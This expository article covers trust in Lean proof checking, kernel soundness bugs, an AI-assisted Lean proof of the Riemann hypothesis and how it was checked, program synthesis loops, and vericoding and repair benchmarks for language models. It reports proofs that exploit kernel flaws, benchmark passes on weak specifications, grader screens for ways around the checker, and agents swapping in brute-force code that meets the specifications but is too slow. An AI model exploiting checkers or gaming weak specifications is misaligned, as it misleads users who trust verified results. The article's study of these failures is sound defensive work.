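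Lean keeps the part that must be trusted small. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes its two levels. A large, extensible layer translates what a person or an AI system writes into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the result step by step. Bugs in the large layer, or in an AI system that generates proofs, can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.

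### What a Lean verdict rests on

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and describes four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, given everything the file imports |
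| List of axioms | Neither the theorem nor anything it depends on has a gap or an invented axiom |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel goes through them again, so no code slipped in an unchecked theorem |
| comparator | The proof passes outside the reach of its own code, and proves exactly the statement in a separate file that the user trusts |

The list of axioms a proof depends on matters because a valid proof can still be worthless. For example, anyone can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also lets authors mark an unfinished step with "sorry", which the system records as an extra axiom. A genuine proof should depend on no axioms beyond the three that are standard in Lean's logic.

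Lean usually checks a proof without using its compiler, which turns Lean code into something a processor can run. But when a proof includes a large calculation, Lean can run the calculation as compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The trusted base then includes the compiler and many library annotations. Readers can identify these proofs because they depend on an axiom named Lean.trustCompiler, but external checkers can't confirm them.

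A user who checks a proof with comparator still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox in which it builds the proof, and the statement in the trusted file. Relying on the kernel is a real risk, since two kernel errors came to light within a week in July 2026, and either could have let a false theorem through. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that error required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not endanger users of comparator.

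A bug in Lean's kernel came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Ramana Kumar published the Lean disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and had no marked gaps, on 25 July. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

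The obvious defence is to write several independent kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, did not have the July bug. But it had a different one, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both. Independent kernels therefore protect well against accidental errors, which would pass only if two unrelated bugs coincided, but less well against an adversary, who can combine exploits for one bug in each kernel. In response, Lean FRO plans to make checking with several kernels routine for all users and to support new kernels.

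A theorem about software may also fail to describe the code that runs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use tools that translate Rust code into Lean, and AI systems then prove the translated code correct. They point out that the kernel checks every proof, so AI output can't compromise the soundness of the proofs. But if the translation is wrong, the result is a valid proof about a different program from the one that runs. FlashProve has a similar gap, since its developers don't promise that their paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

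*who watches the watchers* reports two bugs found in a bug hunt on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Both were outside the proven code. One let an attacker disable the program, and no specification had ruled it out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs were correct, but users would still have had a program with a security hole.

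### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most demanding use of a proof checker so far has been in pure mathematics, where there is no program to run and so fewer things have to be trusted. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. In the protocol's terms, the statement of the hypothesis is the specification and the library is the candidate. Nobody had read the whole library, and Alpöge said that parts of the mathematics were beyond him.

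The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal version, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In that version, for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formal statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

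This statement came before the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it, so they could not have shaped it to suit the proof. Other people had also examined it before anyone had a stake in the outcome.

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them on 21 November in a joint statement that Lean FRO endorsed. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement in full.

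| Question | Evidence in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the library compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

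The checkers worked on a copy of the proof that contained only logical steps and no code to run, so malicious code in the library could not have interfered with them. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis. The library also contains proofs of a generalized version for a wider family of functions.

Individual mathematicians also ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file, searched the source for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption, and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which those five depend and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt the library on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó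 a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the exported proof, more than 61 billion bytes long, was identical byte for byte. Two of his runs with the official kernel were still running on 22 November, after the certificate had appeared, although the same kernel had already accepted each file separately.

After the July bugs, one worry was that the library might exploit another flaw in the kernel, perhaps by accident. Checking it with several kernels written in different programming languages makes an accident very unlikely. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. That addresses the problem Kumar exposed, because an adversary can't exploit a bug in every kernel if one of them provably has none. Some trust is still needed, because a program had to check the proof about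 con-leche, and con-leche depends on a compiler and a processor that could have faults.

Checking also took much less time than the search. Alpöge worked on the problem for about six weeks. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and nanoda in about 28, though both needed the library compiled and exported first.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein found that six kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the compact edition. His computing cluster didn't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox. The rewritten proof follows the original argument, so it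 doesn't independently confirm the mathematics. But it shows that the length of a machine-written proof is a poor guide to its difficulty, and it makes the proof far easier to recheck.

A sceptical reader can repeat all of these checks except the reading of the statement. No kernel can confirm that Mathlib's "riemannZeta" is the function Riemann wrote about. The one-line statement depends on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, and an error in any of them would leave a valid proof of something else. Sutherland looked for such an error indirectly, by testing whether the proof also yields other statements mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test when the other statement doesn't mention the zeta function, because a wrong definition would then probably break the equivalence. A reader must inspect more statements before accepting the generalized hypothesis, and Rubinstein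 has published an explanation of each.

The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein has begun writing a human-readable account with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize when IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) appeared in December. The institute's president noted that the rules date from before AI.

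## Finding a program that passes

Premise 4 requires the search to find a passing program within the budget. The evaluator can help with the search as well as check its result, because a counterexample usually rules out many programs besides the one that failed.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built a synthesizer around this fact in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). A programmer gives their tool, SKETCH, a clear but slow reference program and a fast program with holes in it, and SKETCH fills the holes so that the two programs always give the same output. For example, a programmer who wants to mark the rightmost 0 in a binary word remembers to add some number to the word and flip every digit, add another number to the original word, and keep only the 1s that the two results share. SKETCH finds that the missing numbers are 0 and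 1, respectively.

The method behind it now goes by the name of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It keeps a list E of inputs, which starts empty.

1. Synthesise: look for a program in the permitted space that meets the specification on every input in E. If there is none, stop and report that the space contains no solution.
2. Verify: look for an input on which this program violates the specification. If there is none, return the program.
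3. Add the input to E and go back to step 1.

Step 1 is easier than the full problem because the program has to work only for the few inputs in E. Existing solvers can handle both steps.

Suppose the function f should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The permitted programs are x, y and "if a ≥ b then c, else d", where each of a, b, c and d is either x or y, which makes 18 programs in total.

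| Round | Inputs in E | Candidate | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | fails on (0, 1), where it returns 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | fails on (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | if x ≥ y then x, else y | no counterexample exists |

The first counterexample rules out 9 of the 18 programs. The second leaves only the one in the table and "if y ≥ x then y, else x", both of which are correct.

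A rejected program fails on some input in E, so step 1 can never propose it again. If the space is finite, the loop must end. In the worst case the loop could eliminate only one program per round, but Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that on real problems it ended after a few rounds. SKETCH wrote the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, in about an hour.

A larger space can slow the loop down by more than its size suggests, because it can also add rounds. If the space for f also includes the constant 1 and the sum x + y, both return 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 0). They therefore fit every input in E after round 2, and the verifier may have to find further counterexamples, such as (1, 1) for the sum, before the loop reaches the right program.

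A language model can also carry out step 1, but it may propose the same wrong program twice, so the loop is no longer certain to end.

### Sampling from a language model

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it for k programs, run the evaluator on each and keep any that passes. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one passes, known as pass@k, is therefore

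pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task in only 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50.

Since nobody knows p, researchers have to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c passed. Putting c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average when k is more than 1. A better method looks at every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n. Write C(n, k) for the number of such groups. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one success is

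1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Each group is a set of k independent attempts, so the expected value of this share equals pass@k. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts passed and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups, 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. Substituting 2/10 for p would give 49%.

The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each task in half of a benchmark, and no chance of solving the rest. With 20 attempts per task, it would solve about 49% of the benchmark, because more attempts don't help with the other half. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate of 10% would wrongly give 88%.

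### Searching with a score

Sampling discards whatever a failed attempt got right. If the evaluator returns a score, a search can build on partial successes. For f, the score could be the share of correct answers on (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 3). A program that always returns x would score 3/4, while one that always returns 0 would score 0. The first is a better starting point because it lacks only a comparison.

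Evolutionary search works like this:

1. Keep a collection of programs and their scores.
2. Pick one, favouring high scores, and ask the generator for a changed version.
3. Run the evaluator on the new version and add it to the collection if it does well.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the best program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models for step 2. It shows the model several earlier programs with their scores, so the model can combine their ideas. It also keeps some variety among the programs it stores, because revising a program with a middling score sometimes produces a better one than revising the current best.

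Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Anyone can confirm that the method is correct by expanding the algebra, so nobody has to trust the search that found it. Many scores don't come with such a proof. If a score comes from running a program on sample workloads, we know only that the winning program does well on those samples.

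### Language models against symbolic synthesizers

Symbolic synthesizers, which search by logic and enumeration without a language model, have improved too. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares a leading symbolic synthesizer in each of four fields with GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5-Coder, an open language model with 32 billion parameters.

Each task came with a formal specification, and a verifier checked every program, including those from the symbolic tools. Egolf and colleagues sent Qwen the same prompt repeatedly, without telling it what had gone wrong, until a program passed or time ran out. They asked GPT-5 only once per task, to allow for its size and the hardware it runs on. The time limit was 10 minutes per task, or 15 for recursive functions.

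| Field | Tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers specified in temporal logic | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Functions built from a given grammar | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

The symbolic tool's lead is large only for controllers, where ltlsynt solved 143 tasks that neither language model could solve, and the models solved only five that it missed. The table slightly favors ltlsynt, because the verifier ran out of time on 42 of its 396 answers and Egolf and colleagues counted them as correct because of how ltlsynt builds them. They did not count 41 GPT-5 candidates on which the verifier also ran out of time. Even if all 41 were correct, GPT-5 would have 270 correct answers, well short of the 354 that the verifier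 confirmed for ltlsynt.

The output format greatly affected how many tasks the language models solved. GPT-5 wrote its 229 controllers in SMV, a readable modelling language. When it had to write low-level circuit descriptions for the same tasks, it solved 150, and 145 of its other answers were not valid circuit files.

In the other fields the tools and models often solved different tasks. GPT-5 solved ten grammar tasks that cvc5 missed, and cvc5 solved four that GPT-5 missed, so between them they solved 147 of 148. On protocols, the language models solved 17 tasks that PolySemist missed, and PolySemist solved 16 that they missed. A user with a sound verifier can run both kinds of generator and take whichever answer passes. (For recursive functions, the verifier only searched for counterexamples and didn't prove correctness, so a pass there means less.)

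Sampling from a language model can produce the same wrong programs over and over. On one recursive function, Qwen made 516 attempts but produced only two different programs, both wrong. Cataclyst, which enumerates programs systematically, often tried hundreds before finding the right one, but it didn't keep repeating the same few.

Egolf and colleagues left out specifications that no program can meet, to avoid confusing the language models. The models therefore did not have to establish that no solution exists, which some symbolic methods can do. But GPT-5, a 2025 model, had only one attempt, at a medium reasoning setting and without feedback. The study fairly represents what each method could do alone, but it probably understates what a current model can do in a loop with feedback.

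Combining the two approaches can also work better than running them side by side. Polgreen describes a method that uses a language model's wrong answers to guide an enumerator. It counts how often each building block, such as a comparison or the variable x, appears in the model's guesses, and the enumerator tries expressions made from the common blocks first. With GPT-3.5, this solved more problems than either the model or the same enumerator alone. The enumerator did best on problems with short solutions, which the language model handled badly, and the combination did best on those with long solutions.

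### The vericoding benchmark

Most of those tasks ask for a program, and the verifier does the rest. In Dafny, Verus and Lean, the generator usually has to supply invariants or a proof as well. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for writing formally verified code from a formal specification. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The language model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
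2. The model writes text for each gap, and a script inserts it into the original file, so the model can't change the specification.
3. The script looks for known ways around the checker, such as a command to assume something false.
4. The verifier runs on the completed file.
5. If the file passes steps 3 and 4, the task counts as solved. If not, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

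Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. It could change both the code and the proof between attempts.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

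The 82%, 44% and 27% in the paper's abstract come from the last column. These figures are based on up to 45 attempts at most tasks, five from each of nine models, so they overstate what a user of any one model could have expected. The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, and GPT-5 solved 38% of those tasks.

Dafny's lead probably has several causes. Its solver fills in much of the proof. Verus programs must handle machine-level details such as integer overflow, and there is less Verus code for models to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof at every step, whereas the models they tested received it at most five times. In all three languages the models wrote code easily but had trouble with the proofs. Adding an English description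 of the task didn't help.

Some programs passed because their specifications were weak. Language models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and a handful allowed trivial solutions, because of either the translation or a gap in the human-written original. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had a poor translation. So in roughly a quarter of these cases, the proof was valid but the task was not the one the benchmark's creators intended. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably more common among the successes than in the whole benchmark.

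Later work has raised the scores, partly by improving the search around the model. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a system for Lean that splits a proof into smaller goals and works on them separately. It solved 69.2% of a pilot set of vericoding tasks, compared with 46.2% when the same model only tried to fix its errors. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks in another set.

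In *SKILLFORGE*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 produced verified Dafny programs for 91.6% of 178 tasks within five rounds. This can't be compared with the 67.5% above, because their system starts from an English description and writes both the specification and the program. When verification fails, the system can add a precondition, such as requiring a non-negative input. The description sometimes implies that condition, but adding a precondition always makes the specification easier to meet.

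### Whole repositories

Vericoding tasks mostly ask for a single function, and their solutions usually take fewer than 100 lines. Real software spreads its functions over many files, and a change to one can break proofs about others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this with a benchmark built from 43 real repositories. Thirty were in Python and 13 in formal verification languages. Ye and colleagues translated them all into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

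In one mode, the agent receives working code and only has to prove that it meets the specifications. In the other, it writes both the code and the proofs. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves that the code meets every specification, since the code may have a bug that violates an unproven one. The grader also screens each submission for cheating.

Vero states each specification as a condition on any possible implementation of the repository. In a bank account example, the condition is that creating an account that doesn't already exist gives it a balance of zero. Lean can then express both the claim that a particular implementation meets the condition and the claim that no implementation can.

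Ye and colleagues used this to audit their own benchmark. An agent that believes a task is faulty can submit one of three kinds of proof:

- the reference code violates at least one specification;
- no implementation can meet a given specification;
- no implementation can meet a set of specifications together, although each is possible alone.

In one repository, a function classifies characters in encoded text. One specification required it to treat "=" as padding, and another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order. Since "=" lies in that range, no function could do both. People who reviewed the specifications had missed this contradiction, which GPT-5.5 proved in one line.

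The audit found 38 faulty specifications in 9 repositories, and Ye and colleagues repaired them before the final tests. Most of the faults were mistranslations or missing conditions. This kind of audit can't detect a specification that is too weak.

Ye and colleagues tested four configurations, each with 90 minutes per repository and unrestricted use of Lean. Two ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the other two ran Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both Claude models and the stronger GPT-5.5 configuration used the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

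| Configuration | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No configuration solved any of the remaining ten repositories in either mode. The time limit partly explains the weaker agents' scores, because the Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out. The best agent cost about $106 per repository solved, the lowest of the four, though Ye and colleagues had to estimate more than half the spending.

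With code and proof together, the best agent proved 87.3% of all specifications. It completed 27 repositories because its failures clustered in some of them. If it had failed at random, it would have completed almost none, since a repository has 63 specifications on average and the chance of proving all 63 at that rate is about 1 in 5,000. In a repository for a "piggy bank" contract, every configuration proved the same 17 specifications and failed the same 6. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, for instance that it rejects a negative deposit. The other 6 concern every state the system could reach after any sequence of calls. Proving these requires a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every call, and no agent found one that worked.

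Such a condition often supports many proofs. In 80 of the 82 runs that solved a repository, the agent wrote intermediate theorems that it used to prove more than one specification. Agents that tried to prove each specification separately did worse on the deep specifications.

### Choosing the code and the proof together

An agent that writes its own code can choose code that is easy to verify. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but takes 409 lines and passes through many intermediate states. A proof has to show what each state contributes to the final answer. Three of the four configurations replaced this code with 164 lines that try every assignment and keep the one with the lowest cost. The replacement nearly restates the specification, so its proof is much simpler. All three configurations proved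 all 19 specifications for their replacements, whereas no configuration proved more than 12 for the reference code.

The replacement is correct but too slow for large inputs. With 20 workers, it would have to try about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments. The program passed because the specifications set no limit on running time, but premise 1 failed for any user who needed the Hungarian algorithm's speed. Other substitutions were harmless. Two agents replaced hand-written sorting code with Lean's own sorting function, for which the standard library already has proofs.

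Letting a model write its own code can also lower its score. Changing a function may break proofs elsewhere, and the repository has to compile before any proof counts. On a repository for Huffman coding, a compression method, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for the reference code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, the repository didn't compile, and it scored zero.

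Ye and colleagues attribute the benefit of writing the code to simpler algorithms and say the harm falls on harder repositories. Their detailed results suggest that the agent matters at least as much as the repository. The strongest configuration solved eight repositories only when it wrote the code and six only when it didn't. The numbers were two and six for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, and two and four for Opus. These counts are small, but Opus also proved 360 fewer specifications when it had to write the code, and nearly all of those it left unproven were ones it had not attempted. It was slow to produce a first version, which left it too little time for proofs.

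Agents also rarely revised their code once they had started on the proofs. In a polynomial algebra repository, Opus wrote its own version of a small function, then tried in 16 separate files to prove that it matched the one in the specifications. Opus was free to change its function, so it could have copied the definition from the specifications and completed the proof in one step.

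## Repairing a program step by step

A program that fails its check may need only a small correction. In the repair form of the protocol, the generator receives the specification, the current program and the evaluator's report, and proposes one change. If the changed program also fails, the next repair step can start from either that program or the one before it.

### When to keep a change

A repair loop needs a rule for whether to keep each change. A progress rule keeps a change only if it improves some measure, such as the number of tests that pass. Alternatively, the loop can keep every change and evaluate only the final program.

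A progress rule prevents a bad step from undoing earlier work, but it can leave the repair stuck. For example, a function f should return the larger of x and y, and is scored on the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 3). The current program, "if x ≥ x then x, else x", always returns x, and each step may replace one x with y.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| if x ≥ x then x, else x (current) | 3/4 |
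| if y ≥ x then x, else x | 3/4 |
| if x ≥ y then x, else x | 3/4 |
| if x ≥ x then y, else x | 2/4 |
| if x ≥ x then x, else y | 3/4 |
| if x ≥ y then x, else y (two steps away) | 4/4 |

No single step raises the score, so a search that accepts only improvements stops here, two steps from a correct program. A search that also accepts ties could reach it. But some repairs have to lower the score before they can raise it. For example, if a step swaps the order of a function's inputs, every call to that function is wrong until later steps update the calls, so the program fails tests it used to pass.

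Judging only the end result allows both of these repairs, but the search may move away from a correct program. Neither rule affects the guarantee, which comes from the evaluator's final check of the whole program. If the evaluator is sound, any program that passes meets the specification, however many bad steps led to it. A program that passes only 99 of 100 tests still fails, even after twenty improvements. The progress measure therefore doesn't have to be sound. A bad one wastes search time, which is a failure of premise 4 only.

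### From evolution to language models

In 2009 Westley Weimer and colleagues published an influential method of automatic repair, later named GenProg. It takes a C program, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails. GenProg concentrates on statements that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones. It deletes such a statement, swaps it with another or inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that the missing code probably already exists there. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, then changes and combines the better ones to make new variants. When a variant passes every test, GenProg removes the changes it didn't need.

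The method repaired ten programs totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average, but many of the patches GenProg later produced passed their tests and were still wrong. Its progress measure was also weak, because when a program fails only one test, a variant close to the right repair usually scores the same as one that does nothing useful. In 2014, Yuhua Qi and colleagues replaced the evolutionary search with random changes, and the random version needed fewer attempts on 23 of 24 bugs.

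Repair with a language model needs the same comparison, because a loop that makes five attempts has four more chances to succeed than a single attempt, whether or not feedback from the failures helps. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison at equal budget in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* The model wrote several independent first drafts. For each draft that failed, it received the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. Olausson and colleagues compared the result with that of generating as many fresh programs as there were drafts and repairs combined.

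For GPT-4 on 300 programming problems, whether repair beat writing fresh programs depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. More drafts make it more likely that one is close enough to a correct program to be repaired.

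Diagnosis seemed to be the weak point. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, repair did better than generating new programs at every budget tested. When human programmers explained the faults in GPT-4's programs, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. These models are now old, but later experiments on repair have repeatedly reproduced both findings.

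### Repair against fresh attempts

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five attempts at each of 421 short Python problems from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message. Every model solved more problems with repair than on its first attempt alone, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs.

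The repair rate depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message for an undefined name identifies the fault, while a wrong answer shows only that a fault exists. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of the wrong answers.

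Some of the gain had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most on HumanEval, but it started low, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the script that extracted its code. A retry that fixes only the layout of a reply still counts as a repair in these figures.

Three months later, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Verma borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries for each failure. Every retry prompt contained the original task, and only the rest of the prompt varied.

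| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt, no retries) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

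For the two smaller models, asking again with the original prompt beat every form of repair, although its lead over diagnosing first could have been chance with the 3-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, all four methods were statistically tied. Verma found no advantage for test output over the bare notice that could be distinguished from chance, even though the test output quoted inputs from the tests that decided the score. Asking again also used the fewest tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

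Verma's explanation is *anchoring*, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it lightly when it should try another approach. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Telling the model to diagnose the fault reduced the copying but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. Adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, so prompt length was not the cause.

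The penalty also appeared in two models from another developer. Across six configurations, it was larger where the model's first attempts were worse, with a correlation of 0.96, and Verma concludes that anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is bad. But part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails more often has more retries in which the penalty can occur. The weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, lost 13.8 points and failed 80% of its first attempts, so it lost about 17% of the tasks it had to retry. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 6.9 points and failed 40%, which is also about 17%. Only the 7-billion-parameter model had a clearly smaller loss per retried task, at under 7%.

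Most of the conflict between Arimbur and Verma disappears when their results use the same baseline. Arimbur measures gains over a single attempt. By that measure, repair with test output improved Verma's models by 10 to 14 points, well within Arimbur's range. Repair looks harmful only when compared with fresh attempts, which improved the models more.

Arimbur compared repair with five fresh attempts for four of the models, on HumanEval. The weakest, with 8 billion parameters, did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout did better with repair, and Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. Together with Verma's results, this suggests that repair starts to match fresh attempts as models get stronger.

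The evidence that repair overtakes fresh attempts is weaker. Arimbur ran repairs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and fresh attempts at 0.8, which adds randomness. Verma used 0.8 for every retry, because at temperature 0 an unchanged prompt returns the same program each time. So Arimbur's comparison mixes the effect of the error message with the effect of temperature. The results also varied between sessions. After two repairs with the same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had solved 90.9% of the problems in the main experiment and 87.8% in a later run, a larger gap than repair's lead over fresh attempts with that model. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but it stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh attempts apparently always ran to five.

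Both papers are preprints by a single author and concern functions of a few lines. They provide little evidence about an agent that works through a large project, where much of the task is finding the fault.

### Agents and real software

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied systems closer to those that programmers use. They gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to Codex with GPT-5.2, both 2025 models, and varied how freely the agents could run code. When the agents could not run the project or its tests, their success rate was only 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens when it could not run code.

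This is partly because in 54% to 66% of cases the agent made a single edit and never revised it, so a report had no later edit to guide. Also, of the patches that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agent's own checks. Tests that an agent writes or chooses itself are a weaker evaluator than the official tests, and a false "pass" gives the agent nothing to repair. Some of those patches may have been correct, since many SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions. The result therefore applies to reports that agents produce for themselves, and reports from the official tests could be more useful.

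*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compares retries on real Python bugs with and without a record of the failed attempt. The record neither helped agents much nor did much to keep them stuck on the failed approach. The average success rate was between 30% and 40% in every condition. What the agent remembered accounted for 0.6% of the variation in outcomes, and most of the rest depended on the bug. Agents fixed some bugs on almost any retry and others on none. Having the record also didn't lead them to choose better files to edit.

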